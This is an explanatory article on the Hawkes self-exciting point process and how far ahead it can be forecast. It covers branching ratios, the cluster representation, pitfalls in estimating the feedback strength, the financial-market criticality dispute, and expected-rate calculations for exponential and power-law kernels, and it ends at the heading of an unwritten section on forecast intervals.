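# How Far Ahead Self-Exciting (Hawkes) Processes Can Be Forecast

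## What a self-exciting process is

A self-exciting process is a random sequence of events in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Earthquakes set off aftershocks, infected people infect others, a reshared post reaches readers who may share it again, and a paper becomes easier to find once other papers cite it. The standard mathematical model of such sequences is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Hawkes suggested using it to model epidemics and the firing of neurons, and seismologists adopted it later in the 1970s. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also lists gang violence and stock trading as applications.

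Each event in a self-exciting process makes further events more likely, so a small chance difference today might grow into a large one later and make a long-range forecast of little use. How much this limits a forecast depends on how strong the feedback is and on what is being forecast.

### Events and their intensity

A point process is a random sequence of event times t₁, t₂, t₃, … Its intensity λ(t) is the expected number of events per unit time at time t, given everything that happened before t. More precisely, it is the expected number of events in a short interval after t, given that history, divided by the length of the interval, in the limit as the length goes to zero. Because the history is random, the intensity is usually random too.

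In a Poisson process, past events don't affect future ones. If events arrive at a constant rate of 10 a month, the gaps between them are independent and average a tenth of a month, and a busy week doesn't make the next week any more or less likely to be busy. A forecaster who knows the rate can't improve a forecast by studying past events, whatever the horizon h (the time between making a forecast and the moment or period it concerns).

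Feedback adds randomness, but it also ties the future to the recent past, so past events can help a forecaster. If there is no feedback and the rate is known, the history doesn't improve even tomorrow's forecast.

### The Hawkes intensity

Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, let the past act on the present by plain addition. In today's usual symbols:

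λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over all events tᵢ before t

Here μ is the background rate, the rate of events that no earlier event triggered. The function φ is called the kernel, and an event that occurred u time units ago adds φ(u) to the present intensity. The kernel is never negative, so in this model an event can raise but never lower the chance of later events.

The area under the kernel is the branching ratio:

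n = ∫ φ(u) du, over all ages u from 0 to infinity

The branching ratio n is the average number of events that one event triggers directly. An event of age u directly triggers new events at an expected rate of φ(u), so n is the integral of φ over all ages.

The kernel is n multiplied by a probability distribution of delays. The number n is the average number of direct offspring per event, and the delay distribution determines when they arrive. Two processes with the same n and background rate have the same average level of activity, even if chains of events last hours in one and years in the other.

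Much of the applied work uses one of two families of kernel. The exponential kernel, φ(u) = nβe^(−βu), has a mean delay of 1/β, and Laub and colleagues call it by far the most common choice. It is attractive partly because it simplifies computation. The current intensity summarizes everything in the history that affects the future, so a forecaster can store that one number instead of the list of past event times. Seismologists prefer a power law, in which an event's influence falls off much more slowly; aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. A forecaster using a power law has to keep the list, because the ages of old events still matter and no single number can summarize them.

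The calculations that follow use a background rate of μ = 2 events a month, an exponential kernel with a mean delay of one month (β = 1 per month), and a branching ratio of n = 0.8. The kernel is then φ(u) = 0.8e^(−u), with u in months.

After a long period without events, the intensity has fallen to the background rate of 2. An event then raises it to 2.8, and half a month later it has dropped to about 2.49. If a second event occurs then, the intensity rises by 0.8 again, to 3.29, and after another month without events it falls to 2.47. Every event adds the same jump, and every jump fades at the same rate. Such quiet periods are unusual in this process, however. Its average intensity is 10, most of which is due to earlier events.

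### Clusters as family trees

The same process has a second description, which makes most of its arithmetic easier. In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, showed that every stationary self-exciting process with a finite intensity (stationary meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time) is equivalent to a population with immigration and births. The construction goes like this:

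1. Background events, the "immigrants", arrive as a Poisson process at rate μ.
2. Each of them produces a random number of direct offspring. The number follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, and the kernel sets the delays.
3. Every offspring produces its own offspring by the same rule, independently of all the others, and so on down the generations.

A background event together with all its direct and indirect descendants forms a cluster. An observer sees the events from all clusters on a single timeline, without labels showing which cluster each event belongs to.

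A background event has on average n children, n² grandchildren and nᵏ descendants in generation k. If n is below 1, these add up to n/(1−n) descendants, so a cluster, including its founder, has 1/(1−n) events on average. In the running example, the average cluster has 5 events, made up of the founder and 4 descendants.

The distribution of cluster sizes is very lopsided. With n = 0.8, about 45% of background events trigger nothing, and about 61% of clusters contain only one or two events. Rare large clusters raise the average to 5 events.

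The events carry no labels, so the family tree has to be inferred, and the model gives only probabilities for it. An event that arrives when the intensity is λ is a background event with probability μ/λ. In the trace above, the intensity was about 2.49 when the second event arrived, so there is a 2/2.49, or about 80%, chance that it was a background event and about a 20% chance that the first event triggered it. At the average intensity of 10, a new event is four times as likely to have been triggered by an earlier event as to be a background event.

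The tree may also misrepresent how the events arose. Hawkes showed in the 1971 paper that a process with no triggering, whose rate drifts up and down at random, can have the same average rate and the same correlations over time as a self-exciting one. Bunching alone therefore does not prove that events cause one another.

### The three regimes and the mean rate

A Hawkes process is subcritical when its branching ratio n is below 1, critical when n equals 1, and supercritical when n is above 1.

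In the subcritical regime activity settles around a steady average. Call that average m. Background events contribute μ to it. Every event, of whatever kind, triggers n others directly, so triggered events occur at an average rate of n × m. Together:

m = μ + nm, and so m = μ/(1−n)

Counting clusters gives the same mean rate, since μ clusters start per unit time and each contains 1/(1−n) events on average. In the running example, m = 2/(1−0.8) = 10 events a month. Two of the ten are background events and the other eight are triggered. Of those eight, 1.6 are children of the background events, 1.28 are grandchildren, and the rest belong to later generations.

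So 80% of the events are triggered, which matches n = 0.8. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, derive this equality by dividing the average number of descendants in a cluster, n/(1−n), by the average cluster size, 1/(1−n). Many applied studies therefore treat n as the share of activity that a system generates by itself. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, argues that the two quantities are equal only in the steady state, because n can exceed 1, which is impossible for a share.

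With the background rate held at 2 a month, the mean rate depends on n as follows.

| Branching ratio n | Mean cluster size | Mean rate per month | Triggered events per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 198 |

Raising n from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the mean rate, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. A small error in n therefore matters much more when n is close to 1 than when feedback is weak.

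The formula breaks down at n = 1. Every cluster still dies out eventually, but Sornette (2026) explains in *Critical Hawkes Processes with Random Fertilities* that its expected size is infinite. When n is above 1, the expected rate grows exponentially, although the number of events by any fixed date remains finite.

Real systems differ from this plain version in ways that affect forecasts. A large earthquake triggers more aftershocks than a small one, and a post by a famous account draws more reshares, so the number of direct offspring varies between events, and n is the average over all events. The background rate may also change, for instance with the seasons or as a paper ages.

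### Three things one might forecast

"Forecasting the process" can mean at least three different tasks, and feedback does not affect them in the same way.

One quantity to forecast is the rate of the process h months from now. Suppose the running example is in the middle of a burst, with an intensity of 20. The burst will raise the expected rate for some time, but each generation of offspring is on average smaller than the one before, so the expected rate falls back towards 10. For a distant month, the best forecast is 10 whether the process is busy or quiet today. Past events no longer improve the forecast at that range, but the average rate is still a usable forecast.

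**The total count by a future date** is the number of events that occur between now and then. At the long-run average rate, the total for a year would be 120. A burst in progress permanently raises the total, but the extra events make up a shrinking share of it as the period lengthens. Unusually large and unusually small clusters also offset one another more over longer periods.

**The final size of one item.** This is the total number of events an item will ever produce, such as a paper's citations or a post's reshares. The activity eventually stops, and the total may come from a handful of clusters or only one, so good and bad luck have little chance to cancel. However, events that have already happened count permanently towards the total. Items also differ in lasting ways that a forecaster cannot observe directly, such as quality, and an early count gives clues about those differences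 as well as about luck. The natural comparison for a forecast is the average total of similar items, rather than a long-run monthly rate.

### The claim that feedback makes long-range prediction nearly futile

*Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2012) models citations to 40,195 physics papers from a single year as a self-exciting process. *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (Golosovsky, 2019) concludes that positive feedback between past fluctuations and future citations makes long-term prediction "almost futile" and limits forecasting algorithms to two or three years.

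Self-excitation does amplify chance events. In the running example, one extra chance event leads to four more on average, and with n = 0.95 it would lead to nineteen. But Golosovsky wrote about the citations of individual papers, and the argument does not show that every forecast of every self-exciting process must break down after a similar time. It would have to be made again for the monthly number of earthquakes in a region, where a background rate keeps supplying new clusters.

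"Futile" can also mean two things. A forecast may do no better than a baseline, which is a simple forecast that ignores recent history, such as the long-run average rate. Or its forecast interval, the range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, may be too wide for any practical purpose. A forecast can be futile in only one of these senses. In the running example, recent history adds nothing to the baseline ten years ahead, but the baseline may still predict that year's total well enough for some plans. A paper's early citation count may predict its final total much better than the average for similar papers does, but still leave a wide interval around that total.

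A failed forecast does not show that feedback caused the failure. Hawkes's 1971 paper received fewer than 100 citations up to 2000 and more than 2,400 from 2001 to early 2024, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *Alan Hawkes* (2024). Nobody could have predicted this surge from the paper's first 29 years of citations. The obituary gives the model's usefulness in finance as one reason for it. To the extent that new readers arrived from outside, the background rate changed, and even knowing n exactly in 2000 would not have helped anyone predict that change.

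## Estimating the strength of the feedback

A forecaster has to estimate the branching ratio n, the background rate μ and the shape of the kernel from the same event times. The estimate of n can be far off even when the fitted model passes the usual checks.

### Maximum likelihood

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed event times would have been most probable. For N events at times t₁, …, t_N in a record of length T, it maximizes the log-likelihood:

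log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt, with the sum over all N events and the integral from 0 to T

The first term is large if the intensity was high when events occurred. The second term subtracts the total number of events the model predicts for the record, so a high intensity at all times does not give a good score.

The short trace from the running example has one event after a long quiet period, a second event half a month later, and then a month of silence. With μ = 2 and n = 0.8, the first term is log 2 + log 2.49 = 1.60 and the integral is 4.13, so the score is −2.52. A Poisson process with the same background rate scores 1.39 − 3 = −1.61. Feedback adds a little to the score because the intensity was higher when the second event came, but it subtracts more because of the silence afterwards. Two events are far too few to tell which model is better, and a real fit sums thousands of such additions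 and subtractions.

At the maximum likelihood, the predicted total equals N, because otherwise multiplying the whole intensity by a constant would raise the likelihood. Every fit therefore comes close to the observed average rate, and only the clustering of the events determines how much of that rate is background and how much is feedback. Suppose ten years of data contain 1,200 events, or 10 a month. A background rate of 2.5 a month with n = 0.75 and a background rate of 1.5 with n = 0.85 both give that average.

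The estimate of n depends on the choice of kernel. An exponential kernel has a single time scale, so it misses late offspring if the true influence fades as a power law. A power-law kernel can capture them, but an unusually long silence can also be misread as slow triggering. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated processes with n = 0.7 and replaced 1% of the gaps between events with gaps twice as long as the longest one. Power-law fits then put n at about 0.98, while exponential fits stayed close to 0.7.

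Laub and colleagues pass on a warning that the search for the maximum can also go wrong, because the log-likelihood is sometimes so flat near its peak that the result depends on where the search starts. In *Hawkes Identification with a Prescribed Causal Basis*, Rong and Nair (2026) avoid the search by fixing several delay distributions in advance, for example exponentials with different mean delays, and estimating only their weights and the background rate. They minimize ∫ λ² dt − 2Σ λ(tᵢ), which is quadratic in the unknowns, so solving linear equations gives the one best answer. They also proved that if the true kernel is not a combination of the chosen ones, the estimates still settle on definite values as the record grows, with a known sampling error, but these values need not be the true ones. The method requires exact event times and a process whose behaviour does not change over time.

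### Short and coarse records

A record that starts in the middle of the activity leaves out the parents of some of its events. In the running example, about 8 events in any long record have a direct parent from before the record began. A year contains 120 events on average, of which 24 are true background events. If the 8 events with missing parents are also counted as background, the background total rises to 32 and the estimate of n is about 0.73 instead of 0.80. In a ten-year record, the same 8 events lower the estimate only to about 0.79. With an exponential kernel, a forecaster can largely correct the error by estimating the intensity at the start of the record as an extra parameter.

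The problem is much worse when the kernel is a slowly decaying power law. Filimonov and Sornette calculated that, for one such kernel with parameter values typical of fits to price data, 5% of an event's direct offspring arrive more than 489 trading days after it. A record of a few weeks misses that part of the feedback. Events near the end of a record also have some offspring after it ends, which lowers the estimate further.

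Many records contain only counts per day, month or region. The usual shortcut makes each count depend on the counts of earlier periods, but this ignores events that trigger others within the same period. In the running example, 37% of direct offspring arrive in the same calendar month as their parent. *Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes* (Uda and Koyama, 2026) includes triggering within a period. It averages the kernel over all pairs of moments within a period and between periods, assuming that events are spread evenly inside each one. The averaged kernel still sums to n, and the method estimates it from the means and correlations of the counts, without reconstructing the missing event times.

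This makes monthly counts usable, but it can't restore lost timing. With yearly counts, 92% of direct offspring would fall in the same year as their parent. The estimate would then depend mostly on how much the counts vary, and other causes can produce the same variation.

Coarse time stamps can also lead to an estimate of strong feedback where there is none. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a Poisson process averaging seven events a second, grouped the events by second, and then spread each group over a single millisecond, as an analyst might who overestimated the precision of the time stamps. The fitted n was about 0.86, although the true value was zero.

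### Checking the fit by rescaling time

To check a fitted model, a forecaster can rescale the gap between each pair of successive events by integrating the fitted intensity over it. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. In the short trace above, the half-month between the two events becomes a rescaled gap of 1.31. Too many very short rescaled gaps mean that the model has missed some clustering, and correlated gaps suggest a wrong kernel or a drifting background.

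Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, ran three such tests on euro–dollar trades from the first three months of 2012. They tested the distribution of the rescaled gaps, their spread, and the correlation between them. For single days, which averaged about 15,000 trades, kernels made of two or three exponentials passed all three tests and gave n = 0.79 and n = 0.83. A single exponential gave 0.48 and one power-law kernel gave 0.98, but both failed, so the tests ruled out the extreme values. Over two consecutive days, no kernel passed all three tests. Lallouache and Challet attribute this to changes in both the background and the feedback, and suggest that the mix of traders may differ from one day to the next.

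### How errors in n are magnified

The average cluster size, 1/(1−n), is also the total number of events expected from one extra event today, counting that event. An error of Δn in the branching ratio n changes this total by about Δn/(1−n)², or by a fraction Δn/(1−n) of its value.

An estimated feedback strength of 0.80 ± 0.05 gives multipliers from 4 to 6.7, around a central value of 5. An estimate of 0.95 ± 0.03 has a smaller error but gives a wider range of multipliers, from 12.5 to 50, around a central value of 20. Both ranges extend further above the central value than below it, because an error towards 1 changes the multiplier more than an equal error away from 1. In the euro–dollar data, changing only the kernel varied the multiplier from 1.9 to 50, but the kernels that passed the tests gave multipliers between 4.8 and 5.9.

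The magnification mainly affects forecasts of how many more events a current burst will bring, and of what would happen if the background rate μ changed. If μ doubled from 2 to 4 events a month, the average rate would rise by 8 a month with a multiplier of 4 and by 13.3 with a multiplier of 6.7. The forecast for a distant month barely changes, because a long, steady record determines the average rate whatever the value of n, with a higher n offset by a lower μ. A forecast interval that treats the estimated n as exact is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in n.

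### The dispute over financial markets

Financial market researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether n is well below 1 or almost equal to 1 for changes in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. If n is close to 1, nearly every price change is a reaction to earlier ones, and outside news directly causes very few.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, studied 24 million mid-price changes from 1998 to 2010 in the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded futures contract on the American stock index. They fitted exponential kernels in short windows of 10 to 30 minutes because trading activity changes over the day. The rescaled-time test rejected 0.12% of the 10-minute fits, 13% of the 30-minute fits and more than half of the one-hour fits. The estimated n was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8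 from 2007, a rise they linked to automated trading. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged without any matching news, the estimate rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. They acknowledged that using windows this short probably makes the estimates of n too low.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a power-law kernel to the same contract in two-month windows. Their estimates stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the difference, they simulated critical processes (n = 1) in which reactions became faster over the years, and fitted exponential kernels to them in 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much as in the 2012 study. On this account, the total feedback stayed the same while faster trading moved more of it inside the 30-minute window.

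The effect of window length also appears in a simpler estimate. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, showed that over long windows

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the count)

In the running example, this formula would give 0.45 from monthly counts, 0.75 from yearly counts and 0.80 from ten-year counts. With price changes from 2010, the estimate approached 1 as the window grew. But any excess variance raises the estimate, even if feedback didn't cause it.

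Filimonov and Sornette made this objection in their 2013 reply. The number of price changes per day varies by a factor of two to five within two months, and a model with a constant background can account for busy and quiet days only through feedback. They replaced each trading day's price changes with a Poisson process with that day's average rate, so the true n was zero. Two-month fits gave estimates of n around 1 for most of the period, and the rescaled-time test did not reject them. The estimates were still above 0.8 when they left out unusually short trading days. When they joined two simulated records with n = 0.5 whose background rates differed by only 40%, the fit gave 0.9.

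The 2012 study included almost the same experiment with short windows. Each day's price changes were scattered at random over that day, and the resulting estimates fell well below those from the real data. Differences between days can be mistaken for feedback in a two-month window, but not in a ten-minute one. Long windows therefore count changes in the background rate as feedback, while short windows miss slow feedback.

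The reply also argued that Hardiman and colleagues had stopped at the wrong peak of the likelihood. For March and April 2001, the highest peak was at n = 0.08, and a lower one was at 1.11, close to the value they had reported. Hardiman and Bouchaud answered that the highest peak describes little more than the bundling of time stamps within a millisecond, which would make it less relevant than the lower peak despite its higher likelihood.

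Most later studies let the background rate vary over time. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, controlled for outside changes in activity and found that n hardly depended on the window and was usually far from 1. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) gives n = 0.41 for Japanese stock index futures, using a background that can jump after economic news. However, a background that is too flexible can follow every burst, which leaves nothing to attribute to feedback. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, still puts the feedback in markets at about 0.8 or more.

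The case for n = 1 is the weaker one, because the Poisson days reproduce its main evidence without any feedback. Hardiman and Bouchaud wrote that their conclusion holds only if a Hawkes process describes markets exactly. These objections do not establish a particular lower value. Values of n of 0.41 and 0.8 give multipliers of 1.7 and 5, and much of that gap could come from how the background rate is modelled, as well as from real differences between markets.

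### Hidden differences that look like feedback

The same confusion arises in a collection of items, such as papers or posts, when some have permanently higher rates than others. Suppose that no event triggers another and that each item produces events as a Poisson process at its own constant rate. The forecaster sees only the counts. If the rates have mean r and variance v per year, the counts over T years have

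mean rT and variance rT + vT²

The term rT is the variance of an ordinary Poisson process, and vT² comes from the hidden differences in rate. The variance-to-mean ratio is 1 + vT/r, which is above 1 whenever the rates differ.

The mean and variance of yearly counts aren't enough to tell whether a collection of items has feedback. In one collection, every item is a copy of the running example, with n = 0.8 and an average of 120 events a year. In another, there is no feedback, but the items' rates vary around 120 a year with a standard deviation of 42. The yearly counts have the same mean and variance in both.

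If the hidden rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, then an item with N events in t years has an expected rate of (a + N)/(b + t), where a and b describe the spread of rates in the collection. Here a is about 8 and b is about 0.07 years. Each new event raises the expected rate, as it would in a self-exciting process, but only because it is evidence that the item's hidden rate is high, not because one event causes another.

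The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an item had 180 events last year, 60 more than average. If hidden differences explain the excess, the best forecast is 176 events in each later year. If feedback explains it, the best straight-line forecast from last year's total is 136 for next year and 121 for the year after, because the burst dies out.

The remaining uncertainty also differs between the two collections. Without feedback, ten years of records would be enough to estimate a typical item's hidden rate to within about 3.5 events a year. A forecast for any single future year would then have a standard deviation of about 11 or 12, nearly all of it from Poisson variation. With feedback, a forecast for a distant year would have a standard deviation of 44 even if the forecaster knew μ, n and the kernel exactly, because the clusters that will make that year busy or quiet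 have not started yet.

### Telling the two apart

Counting events over periods of different lengths distinguishes the two collections. With feedback, the variance-to-mean ratio of the counts levels off once the periods are much longer than a typical burst, whereas with constant hidden differences it keeps growing in proportion to the length of the period.

| Counting period | Variance-to-mean ratio with feedback (n = 0.8) | Variance-to-mean ratio with hidden differences only |
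|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 10 years | 24 | 150 |

Correlations between years give a similar test. With hidden differences, the correlation across items between the counts in two years is 0.94, however far apart the years are. With feedback, it is 0.26 for neighbouring years and 0.02 for years two apart.

The forecaster can test for bunching within each item without knowing the hidden rates. If an item is a Poisson process with a constant rate, then given its total, its event times are independent and uniformly distributed over the record. The forecaster can therefore redraw each item's event times at random, keeping its total, and check whether the real events are more bunched than the redrawn ones. Lasting differences between items cannot produce such bunching. If items have both hidden differences and feedback, the forecaster can fit a model with a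 separate background rate for each item and a shared kernel, and compare it on new data with models that leave out either the differences or the feedback.

All these tests assume that the hidden rates stay constant. If the rates drift, events can bunch without any triggering, as in Hawkes's 1971 example. The Poisson trading days even passed the rescaled-time test. More data of the same kind may not resolve whether triggering caused the bunching, but a record of outside causes can help. On 18 September 2007, for example, the US central bank set an interest rate of 4.75% when markets expected 5%, and trading in the E-mini jumped at once. An analyst who knows the time of the announcement can assign the jump to the background. Filimonov and Sornette left out days with scheduled economic announcements for this reason.

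An experiment is more decisive where possible. If an experimenter adds events to randomly chosen items, such as extra shares of some posts, those items have on average the same hidden rates as the rest. Drift also affects both groups alike, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the added events. With n = 0.8, each added event would lead to four more on average, and without feedback it would lead to none.

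## Computing the expected future

A forecaster who has estimated μ, n and the kernel can compute the expected rate at any later time from the event times observed so far. The calculation is simplest for an exponential kernel, because it then needs only the present intensity λ(t) and not the individual event times. The result is an average over all possible futures, and any one future can differ greatly from it.

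### The expected rate

Two things change the intensity λ during the next short stretch of time dt:

1. The influence of past events fades. Their part of the intensity is λ − μ, which shrinks at rate β, so the intensity falls by β(λ − μ)dt.
2. A new event may occur. The chance of one is λdt, and it would raise the intensity by nβ, so on average this adds nβλdt.

Let x(h) be the expected intensity at horizon h. Both changes are linear in λ, so their averages depend only on the average intensity:

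dx/dh = nβx − β(x − μ) = −β(1−n)(x − m)

Here m = μ/(1−n) is the long-run mean rate. Daw and Pender (2019), in *Matrix Calculations for Moments of Markov Processes*, obtain the same equation and then solve similar ones for the mean square and higher powers of the intensity. The gap between the expected rate and m shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, so

x(h) = m + (λ(t) − m)·e^(−β(1−n)h)

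Suppose the running example (μ = 2, n = 0.8, β = 1 per month) is now at a rate of 30 events a month, three times its normal rate of 10. At first, fading alone would lower the rate by 28 per month, but new events add 24, so the expected rate falls by only 4 per month. It is 26.4 after one month, 16.0 after six, 11.8 after twelve and 10.2 after twenty-four.

The relaxation time is 1/(β(1−n)), the time in which the expected excess falls to about 37% of its present size. Here it is 5 months, although an event's direct offspring arrive after one month on average. The excess lasts longer because the offspring have offspring of their own. The same formula applies after a quiet spell. From a present rate of 2, the expected rate climbs to 7.6 after six months.

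A forecaster can check the relaxation time against the data. Laub and colleagues show that the covariance between events at two times also decays at the rate β(1−n). In the running example, twelve more months of decay multiply the correlation between yearly counts by e^(−2.4), or about 0.09, so it drops from 0.26 for neighbouring years to 0.02 for counts two years apart.

All this assumes the parameters stay fixed. If the background rate doubled today from 2 to 4, the long-run mean would double to 20, but five months later a process now running at 10 would have an expected rate of only about 17. *Change Point Detection and Mean-Field Dynamics of Variable Productivity Hawkes Processes* (2025) derives the same relaxation time for processes whose branching ratio changes at certain dates. The effects of the old regime last much longer if the new branching ratio is close to 1.

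### The expected count

Adding up the expected rate from now until the horizon gives the expected number of events:

mh + (λ(t) − m)·(1 − e^(−β(1−n)h)) / (β(1−n))

The first term is the count at the long-run rate, and the second is what the present burst adds to it.

| Horizon | Expected rate per month | Expected count from now | Count at the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26.4 | 28 | 10 |
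| 6 months | 16.0 | 130 | 60 |
| 12 months | 11.8 | 211 | 120 |
| 24 months | 10.2 | 339 | 240 |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 1,300 | 1,200 |

The burst eventually adds 100 events, the excess rate of 20 per month multiplied by the relaxation time of 5 months. It raises the forecast by 76% for the coming year but by only 8% for the coming decade.

*Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics* (O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues, 2020) divides the expected count differently, into a part from the background and a part from each past event. Of the 130 events expected in the next six months, about 32 are future background events and their descendants, and 98 descend from events that have already happened. An event that has just occurred adds 4 events to the long-run forecast, one from a month ago adds 1.5, and one from three months ago adds 0.2. Older events add less because most of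 their direct offspring have probably already arrived, and the forecast counts those offspring separately as past events.

### Forgetting the offspring of future events

A common mistake is to extend the intensity formula into the future using only the events already on record. For an exponential kernel this gives

μ + (λ(t) − μ)·e^(−βh)

A forecast that adds only the direct offspring of known events to the background rate leaves out the events that those offspring, and future background events, will trigger before the horizon. In the running example, it forecasts 2.1 events a month at six months instead of 16.0, and a six-month total of 40 events instead of 130.

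The mistake matters little at very short horizons, because few new events have had time to trigger others. But the faulty forecast falls below the long-run mean of 10 in less than six weeks, and it ends up at the background rate of 2. A forecaster who compared it with the baseline could easily mistake the calculation error for a sign that the history had stopped being useful.

Helmstetter and Sornette demonstrated the error with simulated earthquakes in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*. ETAS is a Hawkes model in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. They trace the error to a forecasting method that Kagan and Jackson published in 2000, and say the shortcut is especially bad when n is above 0.5 and indirect descendants outnumber direct ones.

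They also warn against the opposite error of counting some descendants twice. In the running example, all the descendants of a single event together produce new events at an expected rate of 0.8e^(−0.2u) a month when the event is u months old. Adding up this expression for every past event double-counts the descendants of offspring that have already arrived, because those offspring have their own entries in the sum. For an event that is now three months old, the expression gives 0.13 a month at a horizon of six months, while the correct contribution is 0.012. Using the long-run mean of 10 for the background part is wrong for the same reason. Background events from now on, with their descendants, are expected to produce only 7.6 events a month by then, and the remaining 8.4 of the forecast come from past events.

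For any kernel, the correct expected rate solves

x(h) = g(h) + ∫ φ(h − v)·x(v) dv, with v running from 0 to h

where g(h) is the faulty forecast, that is, the background rate plus the direct offspring of known events, and the integral supplies the missing generations. The right-hand side needs x only at earlier times, so a computer can work forward from the present in small steps.

Simulation gives the same answer. The forecaster generates the next event from the current intensity, adds it to the history, recalculates the intensity, and repeats until the horizon. The average over many runs is the expected future. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) uses this method, drawing new plausible parameter values for each run.

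### Stronger feedback makes the past matter for longer

At n = 0.95 the relaxation time is 20 months instead of 5. Lowering the background rate to 0.5 keeps the long-run mean at 10, so the two processes can be compared from the same starting rate of 30. The expected rate is now 24.8 after six months and takes two years to fall to 16.0, which the process with n = 0.8 reaches in six months. In the long run, the burst adds 400 events instead of 100.

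With the same mean and starting rate, the expected rate comes within one event a month of the mean after 6 months at n = 0.5, 15 months at n = 0.8, 5 years at n = 0.95 and 25 years at n = 0.99.

The result extends to several streams of events that excite one another. A matrix of branching ratios replaces n, and its largest eigenvalue determines the relaxation time. *HawkesRank* (2026) simulates three such streams with a kernel time scale of 2. The relaxation time is 4 when the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.9.

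Feedback lengthens the period in which knowing the history moves the expected rate away from its long-run average, which counts against the claim that feedback makes long-range prediction futile. But feedback also widens the spread of outcomes around the expected rate, so a longer memory does not guarantee a more accurate forecast.

### Power-law memory

Many real kernels fade as a power law. The version that Helmstetter and Sornette use is

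φ(u) = nθc^θ / (u + c)^(1+θ)

where c is a short time that keeps the rate finite just after an event, and a smaller θ means a longer tail. For θ up to 1 the average delay between an event and its direct offspring is infinite, although the number of offspring is still n.

*A fractional Hawkes process II* (Habyarimana, Aduda and colleagues, 2022) uses a kernel with the same kind of tail for which the expected rate has an exact formula. For a process that starts with no past events, the formula is the same as in the exponential case, except that a Mittag-Leffler function, which decays as a power law, replaces the exponential. Feedback stretches the kernel's time scale by a factor of (1/(1−n))^(1/θ). At n = 0.8, this factor is 5 for θ = 1, which is the exponential kernel, but 25 for θ = 0.5 and 3,125 for θ = 0.2.

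For the earthquake kernel, the corresponding time is

t* = c·(nΓ(1−θ)/(1−n))^(1/θ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Sub-critical and Super-critical Regimes in Epidemic Models of Earthquake Aftershocks*, derived it as the crossover between two patterns of decay after a single large event. With c = 0.001 day and θ = 0.2, t* is about 2 days at n = 0.8, 126 days at n = 0.9 and 14.5 years at n = 0.95.

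Well before t*, the total rate of triggered events falls as 1/t^(1−θ), more slowly than the kernel, because new generations of events offset much of the decline in older ones. With θ = 0.2, each doubling of the time since the event lowers the expected excess rate by about 43%. Well after t*, the rate falls as 1/t^(1+θ), like the kernel, and each doubling lowers it by 56%. The transition between the two regimes is very gradual for such a small θ, and around t* a doubling roughly halves the excess rate.

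Indirect descendants still matter after t*. *Generation-by-Generation Dissection of the Response Function in Long Memory Epidemic Processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2009) reports that the total rate eventually settles at 1/(1−n)² times the direct rate, or 25 times at n = 0.8. A very late descendant is usually late because of one exceptionally long delay in its line of descent. About 1/(1−n) events can be the parent at the start of that delay, and the offspring at its end starts a cluster that averages 1/(1−n) events, including itself. A forecast made just after an event, counting only direct offspring, would therefore be too low by a factor of about 15 one year ahead, and by more at longer horizons.

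With these values of c and θ, only 8% of an event's direct offspring arrive more than a year after it. For all its descendants, the share is 30% at n = 0.8 and 64% at n = 0.95. The excess from an old burst also fades more slowly than the excess from a recent one, whereas with the exponential kernel a fixed share of the excess disappears every 5 months, whatever the age of the burst.

Saichev and Sornette point out that, before t*, a kernel that fades faster gives the whole process a longer memory. Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the kernel fall faster, as 1/t^1.5 instead of 1/t^1.2, but the total rate falls more slowly, as 1/t^0.5 instead of 1/t^0.8. This happens because the number of active generations grows as t^θ, which more than offsets the faster fading. However, the larger θ also makes this slow phase much shorter, bringing t* forward from 14.5 years to about a day at n = 0.95.

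The exponent 1/θ makes t* extremely sensitive to n. For the same c and θ, Helmstetter and Sornette give a crossover of 4,500 days at n = 0.95, whereas the formula gives about 5,300. Lowering n by 0.0015 would account for the difference. If n is estimated as 0.95 ± 0.03, t* ranges from 14 months to more than 1,600 years. The forecast varies far less over that range of n, with the expected rate of triggered events one year after a single event changing by a factor of about two and a half.

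## Computing the forecast interval

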